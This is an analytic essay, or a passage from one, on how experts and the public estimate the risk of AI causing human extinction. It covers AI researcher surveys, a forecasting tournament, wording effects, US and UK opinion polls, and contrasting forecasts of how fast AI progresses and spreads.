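Asking for each component of the probability separately would clear up much of this. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the probability into four parts for its own calculations and reports that nobody seems to have asked experts to estimate them.

### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 it described the 2024 results as "coming soon". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey. The team emailed everyone it could reach who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. According to AI Impacts, it had 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people answered at least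 one question, a response rate of 15%.

The team asked about catastrophe in two ways. Respondents first assumed that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each respondent saw one of three randomly assigned questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The three questions differed only in the cause they named and whether they set a time limit.

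| Question in the 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
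| The same, caused by "future AI advances" within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A journalist could correctly quote either "5%" or "19%" from this table. The means are much higher than the medians because a substantial minority of researchers gave very high answers, so the median is the better guide to what a typical respondent said.

The answers are not entirely consistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could ruin humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of them together. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave a higher mean and median than those asked the broader question. The groups were large enough that chance would rarely produce the 3.2-point gap between the means, and the much smaller 2022 round had a gap in the same direction. Perhaps naming a mechanism helped people imagine it. Adding the 100-year limit lowered the mean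 by less than two points. Either the researchers expected most of the danger within a century or they paid little attention to the limit.

The question about long-run impact produced the lowest mean, although it asked respondents to assume that very powerful AI exists, which one might expect to raise their estimates. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, so giving more to the others left less for disaster. Still, the medians for all four questions were 5% or 10%. Grace and colleagues found much larger wording effects in the same survey's forecasts of when AI would reach human level.

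Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that nobody can tell how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and in Grace's experience AI researchers worry about those more often than about extinction. The surveys are therefore fairly good evidence that many researchers thought something terrible was possible, but weaker evidence about what they had in mind.

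The low response rate raises another doubt, because people who worry about AI might be more likely to answer. The organizers tried to limit this by paying respondents and by describing the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end, so few quit in annoyance at the questions on extinction. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists did not produce the result. The people who never replied might still differ in other ways. Women, for example, took part at about two thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, though they were only about a tenth of the people contacted.

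The surveys can show change over time because their wording has stayed nearly the same, but the change they show depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The means on the two extinction questions asked in both years barely changed, moving from 15.7% to 16.2% and from 20.5% to 19.4%. The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

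All these answers are at least three years old and predate most of the progress that now alarms people inside the laboratories. In a newer survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In the 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted, but the surveys used different questions, and neither of these questions measured how likely researchers thought disaster was.

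### Experts against superforecasters

AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to predict well, therefore compared experts with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on other subjects. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, and finally joined mixed teams in which the two groups tried to change each other's minds. Nobody could be rewarded after extinction for having predicted it, so for distant questions the organizers rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts.

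Grace and colleagues report median estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters, 3% among AI experts, 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, and 4.75% among general experts on existential risk. The last group had only 15 people. Because the expert groups were small, their medians are quite uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for the AI experts runs from 0.49% to 10%. The superforecasters' interval is much narrower, from 0.10% to 0.75%, so the gap between these two groups is probably real, though its size is unclear.

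Individual answers varied enormously, which the medians don't show. Seven people answered exactly zero. Among the remaining experts and superforecasters, 5% put the risk below about one in a million and 5% put it above 37%. Months of argument did little to bring the experts' estimates closer to the superforecasters'.

The AI experts' 3% and the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys are estimates of different things. The tournament asked about extinction by 2100, which it defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. Most of the AI Impacts questions had no deadline, and all of them counted some outcomes in which people survive. The tournament also asked about a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median for that was 2.13% and the AI experts' was 12%, several times their figures for extinction.

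By 2025 the Institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall, but both groups had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. The superforecasters' good record elsewhere is therefore a weaker reason to prefer their low estimate of extinction risk. This doesn't show that the experts' estimate is right, because misjudging AI's progress in mathematics doesn't imply misjudging the risk of extinction. The Institute also found no sign that participants who had forecast the short term well were systematically more or less worried about the long term.

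The Institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, and a mistake in an early report on it shows why wording matters. The Institute had asked panelists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to reality. The report worded the result, 23%, so that it seemed to be the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. But a panelist who was certain of moderate progress would also have answered 23% if they expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. Critics pointed out the mistake in November 2025, and the Institute corrected the text.

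Another panel gave higher probabilities for a less extreme outcome. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts how likely AI was to cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if companies continued on their current path. In the results that Axios charts, the experts gave 21.5% for harm from dangerous AI capabilities, 21% for cyberattacks and weapons, and 12.8% for false information. These estimates are several times the tournament's estimates for extinction by 2100, even though they cover only about five years. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, because catastrophic harm can fall far short of human extinction, but they would appear to on a chart labelled "risk from AI".

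### Percentages and odds

The format of an answer can affect the estimate more than who gives it. In a separate test on college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute asked some people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, and their median was 5%. Others first read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. Grace and colleagues cite a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude for risk from AI specifically.

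The test changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show which had the larger effect. Both probably influence people's answers. Someone filling in a percentage is likely to think in whole numbers, and the smallest one above zero means 1 in 100. Mentioning lightning encourages people to compare extinction with freak accidents. Neither version is neutral, and quite possibly many of these graduates had no settled belief about the size of the risk before they were asked.

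If AI researchers are as easily swayed, the 5% medians mean little. AI Impacts thinks this unlikely. A researcher who believes the risk is 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would presumably enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many other researchers entered 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express one in a million. Researchers who had thought hard about the subject, and so had presumably met other examples of rare events, gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't.

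These are good arguments against the idea that respondents simply rounded up, but weaker ones against the idea that a list of rare accidents would have lowered the researchers' answers too. Giving a random half of the next survey's respondents the "1 in X" version could settle the matter.

### An audience before and after a talk

In March 2026 Soares gave a talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The event lasted about an hour. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results of surveying the audience at the start and end. About 180 people came, and 89 could be matched across both surveys.

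The median answer for extinction or severe disempowerment was in the 40% to 60% band before the talk and the 60% to 80% band afterwards. Kestin and Soares use the midpoints to report a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because a median calculated this way can only move from one midpoint to another. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

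Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have got more from the counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models absorb human values from the text they learn from, but they rightly say that two people are weak evidence.

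The audience's starting median of 50% for the chance that AI destroys humanity should not be generalized to educated Americans. These people chose to spend an evening at a talk with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and 93% of them already agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their median was far higher than the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023 to a nearly identical question. It was also twice the 25% that 59 leading figures in the field of existential risk gave in February 2026 for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

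Some of that difference probably comes from how the question was asked. Kestin and Soares took their wording from the AI Impacts survey but told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". As in the worked example, that condition can raise an answer a great deal. The researchers also replaced the empty box with seven bands and described the middle one as "roughly a coin flip". That option is tempting for people who have no idea, and before the talk only 17% of respondents said they were very or completely confident in their estimates.

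The rise after the talk is better evidence than the starting level, because the same people answered the same question twice. But there was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted beyond the evening. Some people may have felt they should give the answer the speaker would like, although the survey was anonymous. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors. Still, the study establishes that an hour of discussion can move a person's P(doom), especially if they haven't thought about it much.

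### Is the number worth asking for?

In an August 2026 interview with CNN, Hinton gave a figure of 10–20% and called such estimates a wild guess and a gut feeling. His figure may also partly reflect other people's opinions. He explained in 2024 that his independent view was above 50%, and that he lowered it to 10–20% to take account of what others thought. This is sensible when respected colleagues disagree, but if many experts do it, an average of their figures counts some opinions several times.

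Other critics think the word "doom" is a bigger problem than the guesswork. One writer who used to give a P(doom) of 12% in private now declines to give any figure in public, saying that the word covers at least seven different outcomes. In one of the mildest, people live on but feel pointless because machines do everything better. In another, they miss out on a hoped-for future without ageing or death. In more severe ones, the human population dwindles because states find machines cheaper than soldiers and workers, or a new species of intelligent machines wipes people out and spreads through the universe. In a still worse one, a machine turns everything, humans included, into something worthless. The writer thinks a universe settled by machines with humanlike minds would still have perhaps 70% of the value it could have had. Most people would probably find that value hard to estimate, but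 it means that two people who both predict extinction may disagree about how much would be lost.

According to this writer, vagueness also makes arguments about AI almost impossible to finish. Someone who becomes convinced that machines won't exterminate humanity can switch to worrying about unemployment or loss of purpose and keep the same P(doom).

The same critic objects to how campaigners use the answer. They ask an opponent for a P(doom), receive something like 5%, and then demand to know how anyone could gamble with everybody's lives by opposing a ban. The critic imagines the same exchange about the greenhouse effect in 1900. A person might have put the chance of disaster at 20% and still, without being reckless, have opposed banning all coal-burning machines or putting them under state control. They could not have learned from that probability which precautions worked or what people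 would lose by giving up industry.

That is a strong objection to treating a P(doom) as if it settled what to do, but a weaker objection to asking for one at all. A person in 1900 who put the risk at 90% should have wanted much stronger measures than one who put it at one in a million, whatever else they believed. Much of the confusion also goes away if the question names a single outcome, a date and a set of conditions, as the tournament's questions about extinction mostly did.

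One argument for stating a probability of doom is that governments and companies have to make decisions about AI anyway. Grace points out that people who choose whether to rush or regulate a technology are already betting on a guess about its harms. Guesses that many well-informed people state openly are often better than one that an official makes without admitting it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* similarly argues that subjective estimates can help set priorities even though no objective probability is available. *The Economics of p(doom)* works out how much risk of doom a well-meaning planner should accept in exchange for faster economic growth, a comparison that requires a number rather than a description such as "serious."

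Grace also thinks the surveys disproved a common belief that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. The forecasts didn't have to be accurate for that, because the surveys only had to show what researchers believed. Among the 68% of researchers in 2023 who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A quiz that asked them only whether they were optimists would not have revealed this.

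People who state a number also commit themselves to something that others can check later. In September 2026 Christiano said he saw "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. The phrase "very near term" suggests that he sees the risk as more urgent than when he gave his estimates in 2023. But "meaningful" could describe a risk of 2% or 40%, so readers can't tell from it how far his view has moved.

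## Why do opinion polls on AI and extinction give such different totals?

At the start of June 2026, 27% of registered voters in the United States thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). At the end of September, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

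Polls taken only days apart can differ this much, though opinion may also have moved over the summer. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov found that 44% of Americans thought AI at least somewhat likely to end humanity. A few days later Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organization seeking to replicate and extend YouGov's work, estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely. Rethink Priorities asked about the next ten years, while YouGov mentions no deadline for its question.

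### What the pollsters asked

YouGov has used several other questions. YouGov (2025) asked people to choose up to three possible causes of extinction from a list, and YouGov (2026) repeated a 2023 question about how concerned people are. Three more polls came out in September 2026, the last of them from Quinnipiac. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarizes one by Politico, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the other. In the table, quotation marks show a pollster's own words.

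| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | How likely AI is to end humanity | 44% at least somewhat likely |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023 | 2,444 adults | How likely extinction from AI is within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which causes are "most likely to cause human extinction" (up to three) | 16% chose AI |
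| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Argument, reported by Jain, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Whether humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely |
| Politico, reported by Landymore, September 2026 | Over 2,000 adults | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds "moderate" or higher |
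| CBS News, September 2026 | Americans | Whether AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry that they will |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Suppose someone thinks AI has a one in ten chance of wiping out humanity. They would presumably not call extinction likely, so they would fall outside The Argument's 27%. They might well call the chance "moderate", which would put them in Politico's two thirds, and they could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned. The median estimate among AI researchers is 5%, so many of them are in much the same position.

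Quinnipiac's question is also the easiest of these to say yes to, because something that "could potentially threaten" human survival might never do so, and even a real threat might not end in extinction. YouGov asked about AI ending the human race, though also only as a possibility. CBS News asked about something milder still, since an AI model can harm people without endangering the species.

The option to say "not sure" explains part of the gap between YouGov's 45% and Quinnipiac's 73%. In YouGov's poll 18% chose it, while about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Excluding those people raises YouGov's figure to about 54% and Quinnipiac's to about 74%, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to 20. The rest must come from differences in wording and samples and from the six months between the polls.

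The total also depends on which answers a pollster or journalist adds together. In Politico's poll, counting everyone from "moderate" upwards gives two thirds, while counting only those who were "almost certain" gives 17%. Even the 17% is hard to interpret, because Landymore describes these people as almost certain that AI *could* wipe everyone out, and someone can be sure that a thing is possible without expecting it. Landymore's headline describes the larger group as a majority who are "terrified", although a person who sees a moderate chance of disaster may not feel terror. The Express Tribune's headline for the same finding, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), is more accurate.

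Concern is the hardest of these answers to interpret, because it mixes how likely people think something is with how they feel about it. YouGov's April 2023 poll asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. Of all respondents, 62% thought it at least somewhat likely that an act of God would wipe out humanity, but only 42% were at least somewhat concerned about it. So at least a fifth of Americans thought this likely but were not concerned, some of them presumably for religious reasons. Conversely, a person may think extinction from AI very unlikely and still worry about it because so much is at stake.

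Smaller changes in wording and order seem to matter less. YouGov first asked its concern question on 3 April 2023, after a question that quoted technology leaders' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". Critics suspected that the quotation had primed people to worry. A few days later YouGov moved the question with the quotation to the end, asked first about extinction in general, and skipped the concern question for people who thought it impossible for AI to end humanity. The total was 46% both times.

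YouGov also tested three versions of a question about a six-month pause in some kinds of AI development, each on a random third of the sample. Support for a pause was 57% when the question gave no arguments, 61% when it included the technology leaders' fears, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply. The second version was word for word the question that had drawn 69% support about a week earlier. That 8-point drop between polls with the same wording is larger than the 4-point spread among the three wordings. YouGov suggests that support softened as the leaders' open letter became older news. But only about 330 people saw each version, so the test could have missed a wording effect of several points.

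### Rival causes of extinction

When a poll asks about each danger separately, respondents can say they are concerned about all of them. In the April 2023 poll, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine possible causes of human extinction, and 17% were not concerned about any. AI ranked fifth, behind nuclear weapons and world war (two thirds of respondents each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). Alien invasion ranked last, with 25% at least somewhat concerned.

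A quarter of the public reported some concern about an alien invasion when a pollster brought it up, though presumably few people spend much time worrying about one. Some of the 46% who were concerned about AI were probably just as casual about it. The 18% who said they were "very concerned" are likely a better guide to how many people seriously fear extinction from AI.

Totals for AI fall sharply when people have to choose between dangers. YouGov (2025) reports that in June 2025, 43% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. In August, 16% put "robots / artificial intelligence" among their three most likely causes of extinction, compared with 55% for nuclear war, 34% for climate change, 26% for a pandemic, and 22% for a meteor or asteroid. When Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 for the single most likely threat, an estimated 4% chose AI, fewer than chose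 any of the other four specific threats listed.

The 4% and the 16% are weak measures of how dangerous people think AI is. Someone who gives AI a 20% chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a 30% chance would not pick AI if allowed only one answer. Someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible might still pick AI as the most likely cause.

Forced choices can reverse a comparison between groups. In the August 2025 poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose AI, by 18% to 12%. But 56% of Democrats chose climate change, against 12% of Republicans, and 35% chose a pandemic, against 19%. Democrats had used more of their three choices on these other threats, so the table can't show which party feared AI more.

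Extra options also change the answers on policy. In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans agreed that AI is now so advanced that development should pause. Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, and only 30% chose to stop work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News likewise found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. Many who support a pause may therefore prefer slower progress to a complete stop, and choose the pause when the question offers nothing in between.

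### Answers that seem to conflict

Some answers to YouGov's April 2023 poll are hard to reconcile. Before mentioning any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later in the poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about one way humanity could end, though a few minutes earlier they had not been concerned about it ending at all.

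YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific event to be more likely than a general one that includes it. AI researchers' answers about loss of control showed the same pattern. Any public poll question that names AI as a cause of extinction will therefore create some of the concern it measures. The effect may be modest for AI, since 46% were concerned about AI causing extinction, only three points more than were concerned about extinction in general.

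YouGov got a similar result in early 2026, when 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. A few weeks later, 45% were concerned about AI doing so. AI is a technology, so the second figure should not be higher, but the margins of error are large enough that chance could explain the difference.

Other pairs of answers only look inconsistent. People can fear extinction from AI without expecting it to become more intelligent than humans, because an unintelligent system in charge of nuclear weapons could start a war by mistake, or a terrorist could use a modest system to help design a virus. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 27% thought AI was unlikely to become more intelligent than people, while 10% thought it already was and 44% thought it was very or somewhat likely to become so. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% named humans using AI to harm humanity and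 33% named autonomous AI agents, so a large part of the 73% may have had misuse in mind.

Someone can also consistently expect superintelligence and trust people to control it. Still, expectations of superintelligence and extinction often go together. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) polled 1,770 adults in October 2025, and Android Central described most of them as expecting AI to surpass ordinary people and "maybe even one day destroy us all". Totals like these don't show how many people expected both, because that requires a table that crosses the two questions.

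People who use AI a lot are both enthusiastic and fearful about it, which a single good/bad scale would not show. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. But in June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected its effect on society to be positive, compared with 26% of all Americans. Age may explain part of this, because young people probably use AI more, and in 2023 adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity.

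### Why so few people rank AI first

Salience is how important an issue is to a person compared with other issues. The Argument's poll measured it by asking voters for their top two issues, and only 6% named AI. In the same poll, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

These figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI that high. That is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who ranked AI that high. If believing that AI will probably kill everyone strongly influenced people's political priorities, the two percentages should be far apart.

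Jain's title claims that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Someone limited to two issues might name the cost of living and health care and still care a good deal about AI. Others may think extinction is centuries away or that no politician can prevent it. Many probably hadn't considered the subject until a pollster raised it, and had no reason to connect their answer with their vote. The poll can't separate these groups, though a follow-up question about when people expect extinction would help.

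Jain and a colleague at The Argument explain the result by saying that the danger stays theoretical until people see its effects in their own lives. They point out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has better evidence for this, because it surveyed nearly all the same people twice. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%, while the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the United States went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be chance.

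More immediate harms also worry more people. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 57% about a decline in human oversight of decisions, 45% about job losses and only 18% about the end of the human race. The pattern was similar in Britain in 2023, when the government hosted the AI Safety Summit. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found that when AI came up, 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival and 50% of everyday matters such as jobs and society.

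People can support regulating AI without ranking it among their main concerns. Engagious (2026), a consultancy that tests political messages, found that Americans supported six proposed policies, including a "kill switch" for AI, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. A campaigner could win support for such rules without persuading anyone that AI might end the world, though voters who rank the issue low may not vote against a politician who ignores it.

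### Three years of the same question

Repeating a question avoids most of these problems, because the wording stays the same as opinion changes. On extinction, the best repeated question available is YouGov's about the end of the human race. The table also includes a late 2024 survey with the same wording, reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

| Poll | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
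|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| MarketingProfs, 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| YouGov, 5–7 March 2025 | 1,132 | 37% |
| YouGov, 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

Concern fell after 2023 and then recovered, so after three years of rapid progress in AI the total was about where it started. The first two polls came shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, which may have raised their totals. Each sample of about 1,100 has a margin of error of about four points, so the six-point rise in spring 2025 is only just larger than chance would easily produce, and the later two-point rise could well be chance.

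General feelings about AI have been just as steady since 2023. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) tracks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It jumped to 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT had become famous. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since, and was 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% in 2021 to 9%.

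Pew's question can miss recent increases in concern. Someone who was mildly more concerned than excited in 2023 and is now frightened would give the same answer both times. Answers to more specific questions have become more negative. In the same Pew surveys, the share expecting AI to mean fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in August 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years, most of all among young adults.

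A total can also stay steady while people change their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg asked the same 1,089 people in both surveys, four months apart, what they expected AI to do to the country. Their answers had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position. The correlation for how often they said they used AI was similar, at 0.66. Most people seem to have a real leaning about AI, but a single answer measures it only roughly.

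### Liberals and conservatives move apart

The biggest change in YouGov's series is in which political groups are worried. *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Republicans have overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. According to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans were. Overall confidence remained at 46%, so the national total doesn't show the change within each party.

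Democrats and Republicans seem to have moved apart on AI mainly between the autumn of 2025 and the summer of 2026. Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries in October 2025 and found that political alignment had no significant effect on their overall concern. In YouGov's August 2025 poll, 43% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats felt negative about AI, although equal shares of the two parties thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. By the spring of 2026, 51% of Democrats and 41% of Republicans expected AI's effect on society to be negative. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and each party's share of a sample is small.

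The totals may differ partly because liberals and conservatives respond differently to the people giving the warnings. Engagious told people that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Politics outside AI could matter too. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, but Democrats may have been judging the administration as much as the technology.

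The size of the partisan gap also depends on the question. In mid-September, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. In Politico's poll that month, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, and the two groups were equally likely to be almost certain of it. On regulation, Rutgers found a gap of only 5 points, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanting strict rules for AI.

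### The warnings of September 2026

The September polls followed warnings from inside the AI industry. Jacob Coxon published a resignation post, and then Amodei published an essay on slowing down, which Musk and Altman endorsed. Politico released its results within days, CBS News released its results next, and Quinnipiac followed at the end of the month.

Measuring how much the warnings contributed to Quinnipiac's 73% would require results for the same question from before September. Quinnipiac did repeat a different question from March, about whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In September 53% expected more harm, little changed from March. The warnings may have frightened people about extinction without changing what they expected from AI day to day. Most of the 73% may also have been concerned already, and the parties had begun to diverge before Coxon resigned.

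Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, but in Politico's poll only 26% thought those leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt. Landymore concludes that the public is "buying what AI leaders are saying", but the 26% doesn't show that, because people can think a warning is sincere but mistaken. Distrust can also make people more afraid, if they doubt that the companies will act on the dangers they describe.

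Britons heard the same warnings, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes a similar rise in worry. On 10 September YouGov asked people in Britain whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect", which measures something different from the earlier questions. The total will depend partly on how people understand "realistic". Someone who puts the chance at 3% might call extinction realistic because it could happen, or unrealistic because it probably won't.

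## How is disagreement about the speed and size of change measured?

An axis from slow, modest change to a fast remaking of the world combines four separate beliefs: when AI will reach a stated ability, how fast it will improve after that, how quickly people will adopt it, and how much it will eventually change the world. Two people in the middle of such an axis may therefore disagree on all four. The AI Compass's scale from overhyped to transformative combines the same four beliefs.

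Suppose a quiz scores two invented respondents, Maya and Tom, from 1 (slow or small) to 5 (fast or large) on each belief.

| Belief | Maya | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| When AI can do most desk jobs as well as a person | 2029 (5) | The 2070s (1) |
| How fast it improves after that | Hardly at all (1) | Far beyond any human within a year (5) |
| How quickly firms and governments adopt it | Within three years (5) | Over half a century (1) |
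| How much it changes in the end | About as much as the personal computer, because people move to other work (1) | More than the Industrial Revolution (5) |
| Average | 3 | 3 |

Maya and Tom would both score exactly at the midpoint of the quiz. Yet Maya would tell a 25-year-old accountant to retrain now, while Tom would expect that accountant to work undisturbed until retirement. Tom would also want governments to prepare for a sudden jump in AI's abilities, which Maya thinks will never come.

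Two works published in April 2025 have become the usual reference points for disagreement about the speed and size of change. They differ mainly on whether AI research can speed itself up and how long the rest of the world takes to respond.

### From automated research to superintelligence

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. They made the case through a detailed story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI to do AI research.

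In this argument, AI first becomes so good at programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. This milestone is now called the Automated Coder. Research also requires deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power, a skill called research taste. When AI has enough research taste too, it becomes a Superhuman AI Researcher, and a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. From then on, AI designs its own successors, which starts an intelligence explosion. Soon AI matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks, and then becomes superintelligent.

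In *AI 2027*, the whole sequence from automated coding to superintelligence takes place during 2027. Eli Lifland, a co-author, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they had wanted the story to be as plausible as such a detailed story could be, and that a vaguer forecast is more likely to come true. The story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. A person can therefore accept the mechanism but reject the dates, and a quiz with only one question, whether someone "agrees with *AI 2027*", would not show this.

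The least certain part of the argument is how fast the loop runs. Writing code faster does not make experiments finish sooner, and a better training method has no effect until somebody uses it to train a new system. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, added the time needed to train new systems to its forecasting model, which lowered the model's probability of very fast takeoffs.

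### From invention to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that change will be gradual because of how technologies spread. Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay divide this process into stages. Someone invents a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI. Individuals start using the products, for instance to make simple apps, and eventually people reorganize what they do around the technology. Electricity spent decades in the last stage because factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around them.

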